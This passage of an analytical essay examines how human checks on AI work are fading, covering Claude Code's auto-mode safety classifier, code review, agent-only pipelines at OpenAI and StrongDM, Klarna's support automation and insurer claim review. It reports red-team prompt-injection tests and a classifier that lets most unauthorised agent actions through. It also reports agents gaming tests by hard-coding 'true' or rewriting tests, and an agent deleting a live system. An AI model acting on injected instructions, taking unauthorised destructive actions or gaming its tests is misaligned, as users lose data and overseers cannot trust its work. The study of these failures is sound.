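Anthropic also commissioned outside firms to test the system against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, helped find weaknesses, and fixing them reduced the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack the agent through malicious instructions in material it read, and none succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. This seems to be mostly due to the models themselves, because on average only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded when the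 models ran without an additional check.

### Why an independent test found that auto mode missed 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues, researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich, obtained a far worse result in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026). They wrote 128 requests that a busy engineer might make, such as to cancel an old computing job or delete outdated files. They varied how vague the request was, how many items it might cover and how much was at stake. For each request, they fixed in advance which items the user had authorised the agent to touch.

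The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected items it had no permission to touch. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%).

Part of the explanation is that auto mode exempts some kinds of actions from review, so the classifier never examined 93 of the 253 actions, including 51 of the unsafe ones. Among the actions it did examine, it still missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70%) and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

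| What the check had to catch | Number of cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Auto mode: clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Auto mode: unauthorised actions after ambiguous requests, those examined | 91 | 70% |
| Auto mode: unauthorised actions after ambiguous requests, all | 142 | 81% |
| Paid testers: clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 86% |

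The type of mistake explains the rest of the difference. The commands in the tester study would have been dangerous for almost anyone. In the ambiguous requests, the agent did something ordinary to the wrong item, which had a similar name to the right one, so a checker had to know what the user meant to catch the error. Anthropic had found the same weakness in its own tests, where the classifier usually recognised that an action was risky but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict the 17%, because they deliberately filled their test with cases at the boundary of what the user had authorised.

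Their figure doesn't estimate everyday risk, since more than half of the agent's actions in the test were unsafe, a rate that would be extraordinary in normal work. The researchers tested one model in simulated systems and had another AI model judge its actions, though a person who checked 50 of the judgments agreed with 44. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the environment it protects, so auto mode might do better if the test were repeated. Still, it helped very little in this test. The agent completed about 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 with no check.

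The kettle error was of this type, since refunding an order is harmless unless it's the wrong order. A person has an advantage with such errors because she knows which job is hers, but only if she reads the prompt. Neither study measured how often people catch them. The evidence that auto mode outperforms people is therefore much stronger for obviously dangerous commands than for ordinary commands applied to the wrong target.

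### From an option to the default

In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip the checks. In August it made auto mode the default and compared it with an average user who clicks through prompts, rather than with a careful user. Both baselines are reasonable, but the default also applies to careful users. Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, though some users may miss that advice.

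The change took effect on 14 August 2026 for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. Users who had set their own default kept it, though some others who had chosen a different mode received a one-time invitation to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging users on these plans for running the classifier. Until then, checked sessions had cost slightly more than unchecked ones, which gave users a reason to avoid the check.

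On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before their organisations switched. By early December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed auto mode as the starting mode for the latest versions of Claude Code in the terminal and the VS Code editor. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms that the new default applies on every plan, not just certain ones as before. Anthropic's documentation still suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

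The economic reasons appear in the announcements. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Anthropic sells the use of its models, so it gains when customers can leave agents running longer.

The 25% figure doesn't establish that auto mode made anyone more productive. Its users chose to turn it on, and people with a lot of code to write have the most reason to do so. The figure also measures proposals rather than working software.

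One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that auto mode had blocked something in about 10% of its sessions. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier works, but false alarms alone could produce about the same figure, even if Gusto's agents never tried anything dangerous. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

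Some users have brought the human check back for work where an error would reach other people or be hard to reverse. Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews each comment himself when the agent is assessing a colleague's code. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A cloud engineer at Gusto goes back to checking commands by hand when he works on live systems. He told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens" and that he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

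Cost, trust and better models could all have contributed to the decline of the prompts, but the August default can't explain why nearly half of users had already written broad exemptions for themselves by June. They did this even though many of the possible errors would damage their own work, so the attention a check takes is enough to create pressure to drop it, even when the harm doesn't fall on someone else.

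For people who had approved each action, auto mode turns a series of checked steps into an AI chain, in which a person examines only the finished code. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the only consequence of a failed chain is another attempt. A programmer can reject bad code and ask for a new version, but that won't restore a database the agent deleted while working. The classifier has to prevent that kind of damage, while whoever reviews the pull requests has to catch errors in the code itself.

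## Code review and release: the last check before software goes live

A programmer's change usually goes through several stages before it reaches users. She saves her edits as a *commit*, a recorded set of changes she can reverse, and opens a pull request containing one or more commits. Automated tests run the program and compare the results with the expected ones. A colleague reads the change, asks for any corrections and approves it. Someone then *merges* it into the main version of the code, and a *release* delivers that version to users.

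A colleague's review is a checkpoint only if the project enforces it, and many projects never did. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined five public projects and found that 61% of the human-written pull requests nobody else had approved were merged anyway, mostly by their own authors. An approval can also be out of date if the code changes afterwards. *Who Approved This?* (2026) points out that GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, can cancel such approvals, but only where a project has protection switched on.

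### How coding gains shrink before release

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much developers' output rose at each stage after they began using AI. Mert Demirer also co-wrote the chaining study. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have used AI without it appearing in the data. The table shows the increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

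| Stage | Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | Agents working under the developer's supervision | Agents working alone (their own output only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

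Together, the three kinds of tool lead a developer to open about 2.5 times as many pull requests but make only 1.3 times as many releases.

The researchers explain the loss with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with new effort, such as reviewing. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor *A* and the effort stays the same, their estimates imply that this stage's output grows by a factor of:

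(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

In a model fitted only to the autocomplete results, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 43%. Ten times as much code raises it by 59%, and an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more. The paper describes the model as highly stylised.

Most of the shrinkage in the table happens before colleagues review the code, so their reviews aren't the whole bottleneck. With supervised agents, the gain falls from 741% to 65% before the developer opens a pull request, probably in part because agents write wordier code. The later drop from 65% to 20% covers review, any final testing and the decision to release, and the study doesn't measure how long each of these takes. The 20% is uncertain, since two of the tools showed almost no effect on releases when the researchers looked at them separately.

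Customer demand may limit software releases more than review capacity does. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from at most about 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not grow. A firm that drops review to release more software may find little demand for the additional software.

### Longer queues and lighter reviews

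In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of reviewers said that more pull requests have needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a mid-sized company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The review load rose to match, and AI reviewers largely replaced human ones.

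People who keep reviewing agents' code seem to become less thorough. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of such code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, while their reviews took 3.5 times as long to arrive. The pull requests hadn't become smaller, and approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. This looks like the approval fatigue that Anthropic found with permission prompts. But the study didn't measure how many faults reviewers missed, so some may have learned, correctly, that agents' code was usually fine.

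Among public projects that accepted agents' pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Projects that skip some reviews seem to choose which ones. They skipped review for 25% of agents' bug fixes but 69% of agents' changes to tests, presumably because a change to a test can't break the product directly. Such a change can still stop the test from catching the next fault.

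The reviewer may also be another agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found a recorded review on 71% of agents' pull requests, but only agents had reviewed 58% of those. People therefore left a recorded review on about 30% of agents' pull requests, though they may have read others without commenting.

The data on faults are more reassuring. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Compared with human changes, developers reversed changes by OpenAI's coding agent Codex about half as often and those by the agent Devin about 1.3 times as often. The other three agents did not differ clearly from people. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that AI-written code caused about 1.3 times as many build failures (errors in turning code into a working program) as human-written code, but developers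 reversed it less often once it was in use.

Neither result shows that review is unnecessary, because these changes had already passed whatever checks each project had. Developers also reverse only the changes whose faults they notice. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automated quality checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents and concluded that a merge was not a reliable sign of good code.

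### OpenAI: human review becomes optional

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that wanted to learn how software development would change if people wrote none of the code. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, had Codex build an internal product in five months, and estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long. The "harness" is the set of tools, documents and automatic rules that keeps the agents' work on track.

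Codex produced about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. To review everything, each engineer would have had to read about 2,300 lines a day. Lopopolo calls human time and attention the team's one truly scarce resource, and the team made human review of pull requests optional.

Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until all the reviewers approve. It can also start a separate copy of the product, click through it as a user would, and read the logs. Automatic rules reject code that breaks the planned structure. Few other checks can block a merge, and a test that fails only occasionally often doesn't delay one for long. Lopopolo's reason for this policy is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", though he says it would be irresponsible for a team whose agents produced less code.

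People still choose what to build, turn user feedback into criteria the product must meet, and check the outcome. Codex can take some features from a single instruction to a merge, and it asks a person only when it needs their judgment.

The code slowly got worse despite the agents' reviews. Codex copied poor patterns already in the code, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up problems that reviewers might have caught earlier. The team then wrote down its principles and had agents search for violations and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

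Agents also can't check code against decisions that engineers made in a chat and never recorded where the agents could read them. Lopopolo publishes no defect counts, and he says nobody yet knows how well the structure of such code will hold up over years. The product's users were hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers, who probably tolerated faults more readily than paying customers would.

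### StrongDM: scenarios instead of reviewers

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to companies' systems, forbids the people on its AI team to write or review code, according to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026).

McCarthy doesn't estimate what reviews used to cost. He starts from the premise that a model should probably do whatever a person is doing now. He also suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI use. That comes to $250,000 per engineer over 250 working days, enough to pay for another engineer in many places. Since the arrangement may well not reduce spending, its benefit has to come from producing more software.

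The team began with ordinary tests, but the agents cheated. An agent can pass a narrow test by writing code that always returns "true", or it can rewrite the test to match faulty code. So the team switched to *scenarios*, which describe a user's task from beginning to end, and often keeps them outside the project's code so the agents can't see them. An AI model judges the results, and the team measures *satisfaction*, the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user. The team tests the agents' software against replicas of outside services such as Slack and Google Drive, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching real accounts.

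Scenarios can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for, or one that appears only because the real Slack behaves differently from the replica. The AI judge may also miss the same problems as the coding agent. Satisfaction is a particularly awkward measure for security software, because a user who can log in will be satisfied even if a stranger can too. The scenarios will miss that flaw unless someone includes one in which a stranger tries to log in.

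Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no person reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the replica, which makes it hard to trace a fault to anyone responsible. This may be slightly overstated, since StrongDM says people define the scenarios the software has to handle. But defining those scenarios doesn't involve checking how the code handles them. McCarthy doesn't report defect rates or outages, so outsiders can't tell whether the scenarios catch more faults than reviewers would have.

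### Amazon: did senior approval come back?

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept customers from checking out for about six hours. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. The newspaper attributed this requirement to a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's infrastructure.

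*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that line was removed before the meeting. According to CNBC, which the article also cites, Treadwell wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

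Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. The note may have described a plan that never became a rule, but there is not enough public information to tell. *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* adds that the company provided no data that would let outsiders analyse the causes.

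An earlier incident is less in doubt. The Decoder relayed a report that an Amazon coding agent had deleted and recreated a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour outage in December 2025. Amazon denies that AI was the cause, blames misconfigured access permissions, and says the outage affected one service in one region. It still made review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems after the incident.

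If the economic explanation is right, checks should return when errors cost the firm money, and a shop that can't take payments loses money immediately. The March outages fit this well, but Amazon denies adding a new check after them. The December check is confirmed, but Amazon says no customers asked about that outage.

Senior approval might not have prevented the one March incident that Amazon connects with AI. A reviewer sees the proposed change, not the outdated wiki page behind it, and by Amazon's account there was no AI-written code to approve. A senior approval requirement also covers more work as AI use grows. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code and engineers approve it, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). If senior engineers had to approve that much, they would soon face the same long review queue as other engineers.

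### When skipping review makes sense

Suppose that one change in 20 is faulty, and that a reviewer spends half an hour on each change and catches half of the faults. In 40 changes there are two faults, and she catches one of them after 20 hours of work. If the firm would have noticed that fault at once and could have restored the previous version in an hour, her review cost far more than it saved. If the fault would have stopped a large shop from taking payments for six hours, 20 hours of her time was cheap. (These numbers are invented, but they show why OpenAI's policy for an internal product would make little sense for Amazon's checkout.)

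Automated checks have advantages over a human reviewer. A test works the same way at the end of the day as at the beginning, and a firm can run it on every change. Some automated checks may also find faults that few people would. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes how AWS combines AI with mathematical reasoning to find extremely rare bugs in open-source software.

Major failures also get past human review. Seven organisations, including Microsoft and the US aviation regulator, had outages within five days in November 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, attributes all of them to systems that people had written, reviewed and tested in the traditional way.

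But one of Woodruff's examples also weakens the argument that firms can simply undo a bad release. A faulty Microsoft update had been in use around the world for more than three months before a certain kind of load made servers lock up. Being able to restore the old version didn't help until somebody knew the new one was faulty. Restoring old code also can't undo a leak of customer data.

Tests have their own faults, especially when an agent writes them. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 105 occasions on which Claude wrote code for a project built entirely by AI, and found errors in 15. Eight were mistakes in the tests, four were mistakes in the product's code, and three were failures to update the tests. Claude corrected all 15 before committing the code, so they did no harm. But a firm that relies on tests instead of reviewers needs a way to find mistakes the agent doesn't correct.

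Reviewing code also teaches colleagues how the system works. As Bainbridge pointed out, people still have to take over when automation fails. Engineers who have never read the code will depend on an agent to explain it during an outage. OpenAI's team prepares for this by storing its plans and decisions alongside the code, but these records help only if the agent can diagnose the failure or the engineers have time to read them.

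A manager who counts merged changes will see the time reviews take but not this understanding. Terkowitz (2026), in a memo to Amazon's engineers titled *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. The memo also says that these counts have nevertheless correlated well with results and are expected to keep doing so for some time.

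## Customer service at Klarna and other firms that replaced or restored human agents

In a traditional support centre, the agent who answers a customer also checks the case by opening the account, seeing what went wrong and deciding what to do. A supervisor may review a few of the agent's cases later. When AI handles the whole conversation, nobody at the firm looks at the case before the reply or refund goes out, so the customer has to notice any mistake and ask for a person.

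Klarna, a Swedish bank that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known firm to have made this change. Its own figures support only part of the usual account, in which it replaced its agents with AI, saw quality fall and hired people again.

### When AI only made suggestions

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied the earlier stage, when AI helped support agents without replacing them. Their data covered 5,172 agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant gradually, so they could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during a chat, and the agent could send, edit or ignore them.

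Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Beginners gained the most. The most experienced agents became a little faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers were also less likely to ask for a manager.

A 15% productivity gain lets a firm answer the same number of customers with about 13% fewer working hours. If AI handles two-thirds of chats alone, the firm could save up to two-thirds of the hours, though probably less because people would still handle the longer cases. A firm that wants to cut costs therefore has a strong reason to let AI handle chats alone instead of only making suggestions to agents.

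But assistance can also save a lot if the old system was bad enough. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes advisers who used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code and now type a prompt. L'Oréal's 64% reduction in handling time is close to what a firm could save by automating two-thirds of its contacts. Much of the reduction presumably came from bypassing those screens.

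### Klarna's launch figures

Klarna launched a customer service assistant powered by an OpenAI model in February 2024. *Klarna*, a promotional page by OpenAI, gives results for the first month. The assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and were as satisfied as with human agents. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024.

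The two-minute figure probably covers only chats that the assistant handled. If a third of customers still needed 11 minutes with a person, the average would be at least 3.7 minutes, even if the assistant answered everyone else instantly.

Many of the assistant's chats were also easy. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told a podcast that customers often just wanted to know whether they had paid, according to the trade publication CX Dive. In *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, Floyd March (2025) quotes him admitting that Klarna hadn't been especially good at automated phone menus and FAQs. A better help page might therefore have answered some of these questions.

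Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested Klarna's AI assistant and found it accurate but limited. He called it a filter because it recited the company's documentation and quickly passed him to a person.

In the filing for its stock market listing, Klarna reported that the assistant had saved $39 million in 2024, close to what it had forecast. The Information considered this very little given how loudly Klarna's executives had talked about AI. According to Fintech Takes, Klarna's total spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, so more than half of the decline came before the assistant launched.

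### Whether Klarna reversed course

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. In September, Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reported him as saying that the company had probably "over indexed" on cutting costs with AI and had spent six months correcting this.

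If Klarna had reversed its decision, one would expect the assistant to be doing less. Its reported workload grew instead.

| When | Share of customer service handled by AI | Work done by AI, in full-time agents | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month, 2024 | Two-thirds of chats | 700 | $40 million expected for 2024 |
| May 2025 | Two-thirds of inquiries | 800 | Service cost per transaction down 40% in two years |
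| Third-quarter results, 2025 | No new figure | 853 | $60 million |

The share for May 2025, which a Klarna spokesperson gave to CX Dive (2025), may come from the first month's results rather than a new measurement. The spokesperson also cited 25% fewer repeat issues, which is the launch figure, and an 82% improvement in response times, which is the reduction from 11 minutes to two.

The assistant's share could have fallen slightly even as its workload grew. Its work rose by 22%, from the equivalent of 700 agents to 853, while CX Dive (2025) reports that Klarna's active users grew by 32% in the year to the third quarter. If customers needed help as often as before, the assistant's share would have fallen from 67% to about 62%, a small decline for a company that had supposedly gone back to human agents. This estimate is rough because the two growth rates may cover different periods and better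 products can reduce the number of questions.

When Siemiatkowski announced the new hiring, Klarna had only two freelance support agents, working in a trial that let people choose their own hours, much as Uber drivers do. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was still "very much" AI-first and would not replace employees who left other parts of the company. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped the freelancers would eventually replace the "few thousand human agents" Klarna used through outsourcing companies, so they were mainly meant to take over from other people rather than from the AI.

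Klarna promised easier escalation and better human agents for the cases that reach them, but it didn't announce that people would check the assistant's answers before customers saw them, so "reversal" is probably the wrong word for the change.

Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, signed in February 2026, describes an AI assistant available at all hours in more than 25 markets. Customers can ask for a person or a callback if it can't solve their problem. In the podcast interview reported by CX Dive, Siemiatkowski called AI the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact the future "VIP experience", though he also wanted to offer a person to everyone who asks. Klarna would find it hard to do both if many customers asked. In its report for the first half of the year, Klarna (2026) still cited productivity gains from AI.

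### Employees who left and agents who were never employees

Klarna outsources its customer service, so its employee count is a poor measure of what happened in that work. Its own workforce shrank from 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 to 3,422 two years later, according to Banking Dive, and to 2,795 by the end of 2025. In a February 2026 results announcement, Klarna presented this 49% decline as evidence of what AI made possible.

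Klarna achieved much of the reduction by not replacing people who left. By December 2024, it had hired nobody for a year. In 2025, 740 employees left but the headcount fell by only about 600, so Klarna must have hired at least 100 people. Siemiatkowski had also given employees a reason to support the change by promising to put some of the savings from AI into their pay (Fortune, 2024).

The figure of 700 agents in the launch announcement measured the amount of work, not the number of people Klarna had dismissed. Siemiatkowski says that Klarna used fewer outsourced agents and that those it no longer needed moved to their employers' other clients, so nobody lost a job. He can speak for Klarna's own employees, but he is less likely to know what happened to every agent at another company. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says instead that Klarna laid off service staff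 who knew the company well.

Investors expected outsourcing companies to suffer. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that shares in the call-centre company Teleperformance fell sharply after Klarna's announcement. Outsourcing also makes human checks easier to remove, since a firm can order less work from a supplier without dismissing anyone itself, leaving the supplier and its staff to adjust.

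### Commonwealth Bank withdrew the job cuts

Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried to lay off its own employees, who were better placed to object. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of a new AI voice bot on its customer inquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

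This reduction of 2,000 calls a week seems far too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls are about 333 hours of work, enough for nine people on a 38-hour week. Each call would have to take over 50 minutes to occupy 45 people. The bank may have expected the bot to improve, or had other reasons for the cuts.

Staff disputed that calls were falling. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that call volumes were rising, that the bank was offering overtime and that team leaders had to answer phones. The bot could still have been handling 2,000 calls a week if the total had grown by more than that. But to plan staffing, a bank also needs to know how many calls still reach people.

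The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, and the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts in August. It apologised and admitted in a statement to HRD (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*) that it should have assessed the jobs more thoroughly. Staff could keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a payment.

The bank reversed the staffing decision, but that doesn't mean it abandoned the bot. In Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025), a spokesman defends the bank's investment in AI, saying it makes help faster and easier to get. The case fits the economic explanation fairly well, because the bank itself was paying for the overtime. But the employees also had a union that could challenge the bank's figures, and Klarna's outsourced agents may not have had one.

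### Salesforce reported 4,000 fewer support staff

Salesforce, an American customer-management software company, made a much larger change. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that it had reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 because AI agents were doing much of the work. The company said it had moved hundreds of these employees to other departments, such as sales, and no longer needed to fill many support jobs when people left. The reduction therefore doesn't mean that Salesforce dismissed 4,000 people.

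Salesforce sells the AI agents it credits with the saving, so its support department also serves as an advertisement for the product. Earlier that year, The Information had written about the company's struggles to sell the agents.

Competitors may follow such examples before they know how well the service works. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 64% said fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits.

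### How a "resolved" case can hide a customer who gave up

Support centres often measure the share of contacts that never reach a person, called the *containment rate* or *deflection rate*. A manager can raise it by improving the AI's answers or by making human agents harder to reach, and it is impossible to tell which happened from the rate alone.

Payment terms can strengthen this incentive. Outsourcing companies commonly charge for each contact or each hour of an agent's time, so every contact that stays with the AI saves money. Some AI vendors charge only for cases their software resolves. When the software company Intercom launched its support agent Fin in 2023, for example, it charged 99 cents per resolution. It counted a case as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help.

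Under this pricing, the firm doesn't pay when the AI visibly fails, and the vendor has a reason to improve the AI. But a customer who leaves may have solved her problem, decided to try again later, or given up.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a firm, and the AI can help 600 of them. A human contact costs $4, and the vendor charges $1 for each case that ends without a person. In one version of the service, everyone who needs a person can easily reach one. In the other, the firm hides that option behind several menus, and 150 customers give up. (The numbers are invented.)

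| | Easy to reach a person | Hard to reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| Customers helped by AI | 600 | 600 |
| Customers helped by a person | 400 | 250 |
| Customers who give up | 0 | 150 |
| Containment rate | 60% | 75% |
| Vendor's income | $600 | $750 |
| Firm's total cost | $2,200 | $1,750 |

The firm saves $450 and the vendor earns 25% more, even though the AI hasn't helped any more customers. The firm loses money only if each customer who gives up costs it more than $3 in lost business. Klarna has some reason to keep customers from giving up, because an annoyed shopper can choose another way to pay next time, whereas someone with a mortgage and a salary account at a bank can't leave as easily.

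There is little evidence that Klarna deliberately made human agents hard to reach, and when Orosz tested the assistant in 2024, it quickly handed him over to one. But a firm that sets a containment target should also check how many customers come back with the same problem through any channel, and call a random sample of customers whose cases it marked as resolved.

Customers may also leave satisfied with a wrong answer. An Air Canada chatbot gave a customer a refund policy that didn't exist, and the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The airline had to pay him anyway, but only after he discovered the error and pursued a claim, which many customers would not do over a small amount.

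### What is known about quality

Klarna reports that customers are as satisfied with its assistant as with human agents, and that satisfaction didn't fall after the launch. But Leggett told CX Dive that customers complained about generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle complicated questions. Both accounts can be true because the assistant and the human agents deal with different cases. Siemiatkowski says that AI often handles basic tasks more efficiently, while customers with complex problems tend to be happier with a skilled person.

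Suppose AI satisfies 90% of customers with easy questions but only 50% with hard ones, while human agents satisfy 85% and 75%. If 90% of the AI's cases are easy and 80% of the human agents' cases are hard, the AI scores 86% overall and the human agents score 77%. A manager who looked only at those averages might give the AI the hard cases too, which would make the service worse.

Klarna surveys customers on whether it resolved their problem and how satisfied they were. Asking about both is more useful than asking about satisfaction alone, but customers who gave up may be less likely to respond. A stronger test would randomly assign similar cases to AI or human agents, then check later whether each problem was solved.

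In 2025, Salesforce's AI researchers published CRMArena-Pro, which tests whether AI agents correctly complete simulated business tasks, including customer service. The best agents completed about 58% of tasks when they had all the information at the start, but only about 35% when they had to ask for some of it. Models have improved a lot since then, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. The gap still suggests that a firm should test agents on whole conversations, because customers often leave out something important when they first describe a problem.

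The firms still have a good case for automating simple requests. A customer who wants to know whether a payment went through can get an answer in seconds, at any hour, in more than 35 languages. Without automation, the customer may have to wait in a queue or find nobody available at night. Siemiatkowski said outsourced agents traditionally had limited knowledge of the product and followed rigid templates, so removing them from easy cases may have removed very little checking.

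AI has also made it cheaper for Klarna to serve more customers. Spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later, but the number of active users grew faster, so spending per user fell by about 10%. Klarna's service cost per transaction had already fallen from 32 cents in early 2023 to 19 cents in early 2025. Siemiatkowski promised customers "better prices" when the assistant launched, but these figures don't show how much of the saving customers received.

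## Insurance claims and medical coverage: when a required human review becomes a formality

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds, whereas no law obliged Klarna to have a person read its assistant's replies. An insurer can't abolish the doctor's review, but it can make each one much faster. Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest insurers, face lawsuits alleging that software in effect made the decisions their doctors were supposed to make. Both companies deny it, and neither case has reached a verdict.

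### Why cheaper reviews can mean more denials

A *claim* is a request for payment after treatment. For expensive care, insurers often require *prior authorization*, or approval in advance. In both cases the insurer may ask whether the care is *medically necessary*. Typically, staff enter a claim, a nurse screens it, and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, decides. Former insurance executives told ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, that processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars.

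This expense used to protect patients with small claims. Suppose a review costs $300 and a blood test costs $200. The insurer would lose $100 by reviewing and rejecting the claim, so it pays even if the test was plainly unnecessary. If software cuts the cost of the review to a few cents, rejecting the claim saves almost the full $200. An insurer that can decide more claims per reviewer therefore saves on wages and can also profitably reject claims it used to pay.

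If an insurer's automated system wrongly approves a claim, the insurer or the employer funding the plan pays money it didn't owe, and either can audit the payments later. If the system wrongly denies a claim, the patient pays, the clinic goes unpaid, or the patient goes without care, and the insurer loses nothing unless someone appeals. The insurer therefore has much less reason to check denials than approvals, which is why the law requires a doctor to review denials.

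### Cigna's PxDx and the 1.2-second review

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the billed test or treatment necessary. If so, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director for denial. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to do 50.

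According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full-time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

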